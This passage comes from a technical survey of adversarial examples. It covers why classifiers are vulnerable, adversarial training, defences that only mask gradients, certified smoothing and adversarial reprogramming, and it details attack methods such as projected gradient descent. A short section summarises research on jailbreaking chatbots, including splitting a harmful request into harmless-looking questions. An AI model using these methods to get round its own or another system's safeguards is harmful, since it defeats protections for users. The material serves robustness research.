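The z's are the input's coordinates after a rotation. The network is perfect if every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. Training on 50 million fresh points brought every α into this range. When the researchers limited the training set to one million points, most of the 500 coefficients were wrong (the paper gives both 325 and 394), yet the network still made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point has a little of its length in every coordinate, so the wrong coefficients average out. An attacker can move the point until most of its length lies in the coordinates with the worst coefficients.

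More data isn't a complete answer even here, because the ordinary network with two hidden layers also saw 50 million points and remained vulnerable. The training objective matters too. Gilmer and colleagues started the quadratic network at a perfect solution and kept training it. The average loss kept falling, but the worst-case loss rose, and adversarial examples returned within 1,000 steps. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues made a classifier somewhat more accurate under attack by removing the training images that ten small networks always got wrong. They used weak attacks, so this is only modest evidence that the choice of examples matters as well as their number.

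### Patterns that work but that people don't use

All of these accounts attribute adversarial examples to a defect, such as leftover errors or noise in the weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed instead that the network has learned something true about the data.

They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has done their worst:

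$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose every value in a CIFAR-10-sized image is 0.01 brighter than mid-grey in one class and 0.01 darker in the other, plus random noise of size 0.1. Nobody could see the difference. But the noise in the average of all 3,072 values is only 0.0018, so the average brightness identifies the class almost without error. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the average by 0.031, which is enough to make it indicate the other class.

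Standard training rewards a feature only for being useful, so it does not favor ears and tails over an equally useful non-robust pattern. Ilyas and colleagues built two kinds of training set to test whether photographs contain useful non-robust features.

For the first, they tried to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network used. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image, changed its pixels until the network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original, and gave the result the original's label. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way was accurate on the real test images and fairly robust, though less so than the adversarially trained network. When they repeated the procedure with a standard network as the source, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Networks with other architectures gave the same results,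 so the images did not just encode one network's weights.

The other experiment is stranger. It goes like this:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class as the target, say "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes a standard network classify the image as a cat.
3. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on it from scratch, and test that network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

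To a person, the training set just looks mislabelled. In one version Ilyas and colleagues drew the target at random for each image. In another, every class had a fixed target, so that all dogs might become cats. The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images, for CIFAR-10 and for a simplified version of ImageNet:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
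| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The version with fixed targets is the harder test, because a network that learned what a dog looks like from this training set would label every real dog a cat. The network could reach 43.7% only by learning patterns in the perturbations that also appear in real cat photographs.

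If different networks learn the same patterns from similar data, an attack on one should often work on another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50.

In one of several published replies to Ilyas and colleagues, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial perturbations that do not transfer between networks, and found that they could not be used to train a useful classifier. Some adversarial examples are therefore bugs, which Ilyas and colleagues accept. They claim only that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable.

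Gabriel Goh objected that a perturbation can also slightly alter the features people use. He found that a network trained on the random-target images can get a little of its accuracy from these changes. They can't explain the fixed-target result, where visible features mostly point to the wrong answer. Goh also observed that the definitions are too loose, because adding a useless fragile feature to a useful robust one can produce a "useful non-robust" feature. Ilyas and colleagues conceded this but replied that classifiers trained on such mixtures would not have worked on real test images.

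The objection I find hardest to set aside on their behalf would be that "useful" may mean useful only for one kind of training.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that these patterns work poorly outside supervised learning, for instance when a network learns without labels by filling in hidden parts of images. Features that people recognise transfer much better. The patterns may therefore be shortcuts for assigning labels, which is still enough for a classifier to depend on them.

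### How much of image space counts as a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues ask which images a network would accept as a cat, including images that no camera would ever produce. For each class c they define the network's "perceptual manifold" as the set of all inputs to which it assigns that class with high confidence:

$$\{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

To draw samples from this set, they start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient steps until the network's confidence in the class passes 0.9. They then measure in how many directions the samples vary. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, the participation ratio is

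$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Four equal variances give a ratio of 4. Variances of 9, 1, 0 and 0 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is in one direction.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. On ImageNet, it was over 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a standard network and about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results, and its figure for "a photo of a bedroom" was no different from its figure for a string of random letters.

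Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the set for each class fills so much of image space that every image lies close to it. They illustrate this with a model in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6} - R\Big\}^2$$

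where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6, so each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, only the part beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. In simulations with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. That is still far more than an attacker may use, since a budget of 8/255 allows a squared L2 distance of at most 3. The model gives a reason for distance to fall as dimension rises, but it doesn't explain why real perturbations can be so small.

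The account predicts that more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. This held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the most robust of which had a ratio of about 250. Samples grown from noise looked like the animal in a few classes where the ratio was lowest, such as deer at 80. But one network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, so a network can become much more robust while its sets remain very large.

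The correlation doesn't establish which causes the other. Adversarial training changes many things in a network at once, so it may produce a smaller set and robustness separately. None of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to reduce the dimension.

The high participation ratio may also result from starting the samples as random noise. Noise varies almost equally in every direction, so its ratio is already close to the maximum. If a tiny change raises a network's confidence above 0.9, the samples are still nearly noise, and their high ratio mostly reflects how close the set lies to noise. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from photographs and found slightly shorter distances that ranked the networks similarly. This supports their distances, but it doesn't test whether the dimension depends on the starting point.

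A cut-off of 0.9 also excludes most real photographs from a robust network's set, because robust networks assign them 60% to 70% confidence, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. The comparison with people is uneven because the figure of 10 comes from existing photographs, whereas the network's figure covers every possible input. People would also recognise a cat in a photograph with some noise added, and noise can vary in all 3,072 directions. The gap between 3,060 and 10 probably reflects a real difference, but its size depends heavily on these choices.

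### Crowded representations

A network may also be vulnerable because of how it stores features. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. When the directions overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others:

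$$\text{reading for feature } j = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so the sum stays small, but an attacker can activate many. If 50 features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, increasing the strength of each by 0.05 raises the reading for "cat" by 0.25, although the image shows no more of a cat than before.

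Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They tested this on small networks given 100 features to store in 20 units. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable, apart from a dip when features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

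In a real network, ResNet-18, they could not change superposition or measure it directly. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's output from a few features at a time, and found that the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of more robust networks more accurately. Less superposition would produce this result, but so might any other change that makes the outputs simpler. In their tests, projected gradient descent also raised the number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351.

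Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could calculate the right answer after any perturbation. A linear network reads evidence for k classes, squeezes it through m units, and picks the class with the most evidence. The best L2 perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k is proportional to

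$$W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

where the matrix W_e maps the input to the m units and w_k and w_j are the directions for the two classes. The perturbations that projected gradient descent found matched this formula closely, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. By itself the match proves little, because the formula holds for any linear network of this form. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same criticism.

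A better test is to give the network as many units as classes, so that it doesn't have to squeeze them into fewer units. When the researchers did this, they found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. They also varied how often different features occurred together in the data, which affects how a network arranges them. When the features were independent, networks trained from different starting points arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between networks. When the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% of attacks transferred.

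Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how an attack would affect classes other than its source and target. The predictions correlated with the actual effects at 0.89 when the layer had two units, but at only 0.16 when it had ten. Ordinary networks have more than ten units there and are still easy to attack, so overlap between the final class directions can't be the whole cause. Overlap in earlier layers might contribute, but the experiment did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

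### Do the perturbations sway people?

Several of these accounts assume that networks respond to something people ignore. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They designed perturbations to fool several networks at once and showed people the altered images for a fraction of a second. People made more mistakes on these than on images with the same perturbation added upside down. An upside-down perturbation degrades the image just as much, so the extra mistakes came from the perturbation's pattern.

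In 2023 Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues tested people without the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered copies of the same photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when neither copy looked anything like a cat. The effect is far weaker than in networks, which change their answer outright. Still, it suggests that people are slightly sensitive to some of the same patterns, and that people and networks differ partly in degree.

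### Which accounts can be true together

The geometric argument is compatible with all the others. It explains why a very small set of errors can lie close to most inputs, but not which errors a network makes. Non-robust features are also compatible with tilted boundaries. Suppose one measurement averages 1 or −1 depending on the class, with noise of size 1, and another averages 0.1 or −0.1, with noise of size 0.05. The most accurate linear classifier gives the second measurement 40 times the weight of the first, so its boundary tilts steeply, and an attacker can cross it by changing the second measurement by 0.15. Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilt to overfitting, but here it results from a measurement that predicts the class.

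Ordinary training on much more data would help test the two explanations. It should make a network more robust if the weights an attacker exploits are noise from a limited training set, as in Schmidt's model, but if those weights reflect patterns that hold for all photographs, the network should remain just as dependent on those patterns. The results from the mislabelled training sets support the second explanation for at least some perturbations, because a network could not have learned to classify new photographs from one training set's noise.

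Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to non-robust features in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues attribute it to superposition, arguing that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on how the network stores it. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to change how much features overlap while keeping the images, the accuracy and the width of the network the same. Gorton and Lewis say that no method yet exists for doing this in real networks.

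Researchers could test the perceptual-manifold account sooner by training a network to reject noise-like images, without showing it any adversarial examples, until the participation ratio falls to about 250. If the network's robust accuracy stayed near zero, the low dimension of robust networks would be a side effect of their training rather than the reason they resist attack.

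## Attempts to make classifiers robust, 2017 to 2026

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images. It labelled 45.8% of the test images correctly under their strongest white-box attack, at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They called this "still far from satisfactory", but thought that robust networks might be within reach. By July 2026 the best figure on the main public leaderboard was 75.3%. Many of the other defences proposed in these years failed once somebody attacked them properly.

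### Training on the attacker's images

Mądry and colleagues started from the min-max objective, which looks for the weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made it as high as possible. Earlier researchers had also trained on adversarial examples, mostly ones from the fast gradient sign method. At large budgets this fails, because the network adapts to one narrow kind of perturbation and has no resistance to an attack with more steps. So they put projected gradient descent inside the training loop:

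1. Take a batch of training images and move each to a random point within the budget.
2. Attack the network as it currently stands, with seven steps of size 2 on the 0–255 scale.
3. Compute the weight gradient on the attacked images, with their correct labels, and update the weights.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new attacks against the new weights.

Step 3 treats the attacked images as fixed, although different weights would have led to a different attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the attack has found the image that maximizes the loss, because the gradient of the worst-case loss is then the ordinary weight gradient at that image. Neural networks don't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, and the attack only approximates the maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

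The earlier classifier with two measurements illustrates the update. Ordinary training gave the large but noisy measurement a weight of 1 and the small but precise one a weight of 40, so a typical input from the positive class, (1, 0.1), scores 5. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.15 turns it into (0.85, −0.05), which scores −1.15 and gets the wrong label. Training on the original input would raise both weights, but training on the attacked input raises only the large measurement's weight and lowers the small one's, because the small measurement now points to the wrong class. After enough updates, the classifier stops using the small measurement.

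| Weights | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 40 | 98.7% | 30% |
| 1 and 0 | 84.1% | 80% |

The robust classifier is less accurate on unaltered inputs because it does not use a measurement that predicts the class. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 95.2% with ordinary training to 87.3% with adversarial training.

Adversarial training also takes more computation, because every attack step needs its own pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each training step take nine times as much computation. The network has to be larger, too. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the full attack, some that could learn from ordinary images gave every image the same label.

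Their CIFAR-10 results depend heavily on how the attacker works:

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | 56.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| Projected gradient descent, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, made on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, made on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

An attacker who has only an ordinary network as a substitute achieves almost nothing.

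### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences of the period made the input gradient useless and left the adversarial examples where they were. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 10 before classifying the image. Pixels at 122 and 123 both become 120, so a tiny change has no effect and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent never moves, and the defence appears perfect. But a pixel at 126 becomes 130, and an attacker who finds enough such jumps by some other means can still change the label.

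Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can obscure its gradients, and show how to recover a usable gradient in each case. If the defence includes a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding, they replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. If it changes the input at random, a gradient computed for one random draw is wrong for the next, so they average over many draws. If it chains together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes, they rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the long chain.

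They then re-tested nine defences from ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Attacks within the perturbation budgets their inventors had chosen reduced six of these, when used alone, to between 0% and 9% accuracy. The seventh, tested on MNIST, fell to 55%. The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, whose network kept an accuracy of 47%, in line with their claim.

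Athalye and colleagues also list warning signs of a masked gradient. One is an attack that fails even with an unlimited budget, since an attacker who can change every pixel at will can always succeed. Mądry and colleagues had pointed to an example in an earlier paper, which reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. With any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The only attack used to test the defence in that paper was the fast gradient sign method.

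After this, researchers who proposed a defence were expected to test it with an adaptive attack, one designed to break that particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 published defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

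### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), by Croce and Hein, introduced AutoAttack, an automated test that runs two versions of projected gradient descent and two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. All the settings are fixed, so the inventor of a defence can't weaken the test by choosing them badly. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Combining attacks makes the test stricter because two attacks with the same success rate can succeed on different images. If each succeeds on 40% of the images and only half of those are the same, together they succeed on 60%.

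According to *Auto-ART* (2026), Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models, and the published accuracy was often more than ten percentage points too high.

*RobustBench* (2020) is a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. To address the problem that Tramèr and colleagues raised, it excludes types of defence that tend to defeat gradient attacks without making the model more robust, and it accepts outsiders' adaptive attacks on the models it lists. Its figures are still upper bounds on robustness, but they are much harder to inflate than the ones from 2018.

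### The best figures in 2026

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model in each category:

| Images | Budget | Robust accuracy | Its accuracy on unaltered images | Best ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
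| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR-10 budget, so 62% and 75% aren't directly comparable. All four records belong to Amini and colleagues, whose method filters small variations out of a network's internal values after training. The records date from 2024 and the leaderboard lists no newer models, though someone may have done better since without submitting the result.

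On CIFAR-10, the most robust model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered images, nearly 13 times as many as the best ordinary classifier, which misclassifies 0.5%. This comparison is a little unfair because the two models have different architectures. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a related architecture and found that the robust models' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. All the ImageNet comparisons used the same architecture, but more than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a related one because nobody had published a figure for the exact architecture.

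### Would more computing power be enough?

Larger networks and more data both help, so the remaining gap might simply be a matter of scale. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million weights, on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

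N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinite data, and it depends on how realistic the artificial images are.

The formula showed that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same computation, a network of 79 million weights beat a leading one of 267 million by about a percentage point. The team's largest training run, on 500 million samples, reached 73.7% robust accuracy, three points above the previous best.

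The long-run forecast is less encouraging. Even with perfect artificial images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best network needed. That would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The exact number is unreliable because it comes from extrapolating a fitted curve across nine orders of magnitude, but an error of a factor of a thousand would hardly change the conclusion.

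Three team members checked the 2,629 images that had fooled the best network and labelled about 64% of them correctly on average. If people would also correctly label every attacked image that the network got right, human accuracy would be 90.5% on the whole set and 96.5% on the images that still fitted their original labels.

Human accuracy, at 90.5%, is close to the predicted ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as a sign that the last 10% is unattainable because the attack has changed what the images show. That seems plausible, but the match could be partly luck. The attack targeted the network, so the human figure doesn't measure people's robust accuracy, which might be lower against perturbations designed for them. Attacking a different network would also have produced a different set of altered images.

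Since then, progress on the benchmark has been small. Amini and colleagues added 1.6 percentage points with the same network architecture. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) argues from the forecast that scaling up adversarial training is highly inefficient, and considers using the computation when the model answers instead. Extra reasoning had helped models that reason in text before answering to resist some attacks, but it was much less effective against altered images. The paper argues that the model must already be fairly robust for this to work. In its tests, adversarial training raised a vision-language model's accuracy on visual questions under attack from 0% to 60%.

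### Proving that a label cannot change

All the robust accuracies given so far could fall if someone invents a better attack. Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that no better attack can break, for small perturbations. It turns any classifier into a smoothed one, which adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies hardly changes, so the vote can't change much.

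Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how far the image can move. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and p_B an upper bound on the share of any other label. The smoothed classifier gives the same label for every perturbation with an L2 norm below

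$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here Φ⁻¹ is the function from the discussion of spheres, which converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. The proof assumes nothing about the network. One cannot prove a larger radius from the shares alone.

Suppose σ = 0.5 on the 0–1 brightness scale, and the network labels 920 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". The 1,000 copies are only a sample, but we can be 99% confident that the true share of "cat" is at least about 90%, in which case no other label can have more than 10%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. In the worst case allowed by the theorem, a perturbation of size 0.3 lowers the share of "cat" to 75%, and one of size 0.64 lowers it to 50%, at which point another label could become the most common.

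The radius grows slowly as the vote becomes more one-sided. If the classifier labeled all 1,000 copies "cat", the radius would be 1.3. If it labeled all of 100,000 copies "cat", the radius would be 2.0, but this would take a hundred times as much computation.

The noise also makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet, where an ordinary network of the time was about 78% accurate:

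| Certified L2 radius | Noise σ | Images with a correct, certified label | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

These radii allow very little change per pixel when the attacker spreads it evenly over the image. In an image with 150,528 values, an L2 norm of 3 allows a shift of about 2/255 in each value, half the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The classifier certified 12% of images at that radius. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes certified radii as still typically smaller than changes people can't see.

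A certificate also doesn't cover perturbations beyond its radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack on certified classifiers. The attack makes changes that are large in norm but hard to notice, such as smooth shifts in colour, until the classifier gives a wrong label and certifies that label. The theorem still holds, because the changes fall outside the radius certified for the original image.

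### What one norm and one budget leave out

A robust accuracy figure holds only for the norm and budget at which it was measured, and accuracy can fall quickly outside them. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at a budget of 0.3 was 89% accurate at that budget but failed abruptly just beyond it. On CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small adversarially trained network had an AutoAttack accuracy of 47% at 8/255, 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255, compared with 10% for random guessing.

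Changing the type of attack can reduce robustness even more. Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. *Auto-ART* reports that when they counted only the worst result for each model, robustness was below the level of random guessing. A model that does well against L∞ attacks may therefore have little protection against other kinds, although some of the attacks tested were presumably very strong, so the result doesn't mean that the defences are worthless.

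Some attacks change an image by more than a small norm bound allows. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites one that shifts an image's hue and saturation while keeping its brightness. It cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, though people would still recognise the objects. Rotations, stickers and adversarial programs also fall outside the usual limits.

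### Are the problems getting harder?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call robustness to small perturbations a toy problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade. Their main claim is that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong and the perturbation is within the allowed size. For a chatbot that is supposed to refuse harmful requests, there is no agreed definition of "harmful" and no natural limit on what the attacker may type. Text is made of separate words, so an attacker can't change it slightly along a gradient, as they can with a pixel. People still find better attacks by hand than any automatic method does, which leaves defenders without a strong attack to train against. Evaluators often use another language model to judge the answers, but that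 model makes mistakes and can itself be attacked. Companies change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the test.

Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones, which were always this hard. Another is that preventing harmful answers may be easier than classifying images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the input. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. A third reply is that newer models are measurably harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the worst attacks, which a defence has to withstand.

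Rando and colleagues recommend that anyone who wants to understand attacks on language models first look for problems as narrow as those studied in image classification. The image results partly support this advice. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by almost 30 percentage points between 2017 and 2024, and researchers could measure that gain only because they had agreed on a perturbation budget and a common test.

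## Adversarial reprogramming, 2018

The attacks described so far make a classifier give wrong labels. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) made classifiers perform a different task. They took networks trained to label ImageNet photographs and, without changing the weights, got them to count squares and recognise handwritten digits by surrounding small pictures with a fixed coloured pattern. They named the attack adversarial reprogramming and the pattern an adversarial program.

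### A task in place of a target

In a targeted attack, the attacker has to know which label they want for each input. To make an ImageNet network read digits this way, they would have to read each digit themselves, choose a label to stand for it, and compute a perturbation that produces that label, so the network would contribute nothing. In reprogramming, the attacker chooses a task. They need labelled examples to make the program, but can then add it to new pictures without knowing the answers.

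Elsayed and colleagues describe this with two translations. Let f be the network, which takes a large image, and let g be the new task, which takes a small picture x̃. One function, h_f, turns the small picture into a large image that the network accepts. The other, h_g, turns the network's label into an answer to the new task. The attacker wants

$$h_g\big(f(h_f(\tilde x))\big) = g(\tilde x)$$

for as many pictures as possible. In the experiments, h_f puts the picture in the middle of a large image and adds the program, and h_g is a fixed list that pairs labels with answers (the label mapping).

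In principle, both could be any consistent transformation, but Englert and Lazić (2022) point out in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* that the 2018 experiments used simple ones that took little computation. That simplicity matters for the claim that the network does the new task. If h_f were itself a digit recogniser that drew a goldfish whenever it found a "1", the attack would work perfectly but show nothing about the network.

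### Making the program

The program is

$$P = \tanh(W \odot M)$$

W holds one adjustable number for every value in the large image. M is a mask of the same shape, with zeros where the small picture goes and ones everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so an entry of 0.5 in W becomes 0.46 in the program and an entry of 3 becomes 0.995. These networks use the same range for brightness, with −1 for black, 0 for mid-grey and 1 for white. The mask only keeps the picture and the program apart so that people can see both, and the method also works without it.

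To build the network's input, the attacker places the small picture in an image that is otherwise zero, written X̃, and adds the program:

$$X_{adv} = \tilde X + P$$

The attacker then looks for the W that minimises

$$-\log p\big(h_g(y)\mid X_{adv}\big) + \lambda\,\|W\|_F^2$$

where y is the correct answer to the new task, h_g(y) is the ImageNet label that stands for it, and p is the probability the network gives to that label. (The mapping runs from answers to labels here, and from labels to answers when the attacker uses the program.) The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss, with the substitute label as the correct one. The second adds up the squares of all the numbers in W and multiplies the sum by a small constant, 0.01 or 0.05 in these experiments, to discourage overfitting.

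This is ordinary network training, except that the program changes and the weights don't. For each batch of pictures, the attacker computes the input gradient and averages it over the batch. If ḡ is that average, the gradient for W is

$$M \odot (1-P^2) \odot \bar g + 2\lambda W$$

The mask removes the part of ḡ that falls on the small picture. The factor 1 − P² shrinks the updates as a program value approaches −1 or 1. Elsayed and colleagues ran 60,000 to 100,000 such updates for the easier tasks and 300,000 for the hardest, which required white-box access. Using a finished program takes the attacker almost no computation, since they only add it to a picture and look up the resulting label.

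### Three squares and a white shark

The simplest of the new tasks was counting squares. Each picture measured 36 by 36 pixels and contained one to ten white squares, placed at random on a grid of 16 positions. Elsayed and colleagues used the first ten labels on ImageNet's list to represent the answers. *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives them in order: tench for one square, then goldfish, white shark, tiger shark, hammerhead, electric ray, stingray, cock, hen, and ostrich for ten.

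Suppose a picture has three squares and the network is Inception V3, a common ImageNet classifier that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels.

1. The attacker puts the picture in the middle of a blank image, where it fills 1.4% of the area.
2. The attacker adds the program to the other 88,105 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that is 264,315 adjustable numbers.
3. The network computes probabilities for its 1,000 labels, and "white shark" comes out highest.
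4. White shark is third on the list, so the attacker records the answer "three".

Early in training, the network might give "white shark" a probability of only 0.2 for this picture, and later updates to the program might raise it to 0.9. If the next picture has seven squares, the same program has to make the network output "stingray". The program has to link all ten labels to their numbers at once, even though nothing about a shark, for example, suggests the number three.

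The mapping alone does little better than guessing. Zheng and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks on handwritten digits surrounded by blank space, counting only the ten labels in the mapping. The networks classified only 11.6% and 14.3% of the digits correctly because they gave most of them the same few labels. When a program replaced the blank space, accuracy rose to just over 90% for both networks.

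### Why a linear model can't be reprogrammed

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained ordinary adversarial examples by the nearly linear behaviour of networks. Reprogramming needs the opposite. Take a linear model whose input consists of a picture x̃ and a program θ. Its score is

$$v_{\tilde x}\cdot \tilde x + v_\theta\cdot\theta$$

where the v's are the weights for the two parts. The program affects only the second term, which is the same for every picture. It can raise or lower all the scores together, and with a large enough shift it can make the model give one answer every time. It can't change how much each pixel of the picture counts, or in which direction. If the existing weights happen to suit the new task, then moving the threshold may be enough, but that would be luck.

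A network with two units is enough to escape this limit. Its units are the common kind that replace negative values with zero, known as ReLU units. Let the picture be a single number x between −1 and 1, let the program be a single number θ, and let the network's output be

$$\text{ReLU}(x+\theta) + \text{ReLU}(-x-\theta)$$

The network answers "yes" if the output is above 2. The table compares it with a linear model that has the score x + θ and the same threshold:

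| Program | Picture | Linear model | Network with two ReLU units |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 2 | x = 0.5 | 2.5, yes | 2.5, yes |
| θ = 2 | x = −0.5 | 1.5, no | 1.5, no |
| θ = −2 | x = 0.5 | −1.5, no | 1.5, no |
| θ = −2 | x = −0.5 | −2.5, no | 2.5, yes |

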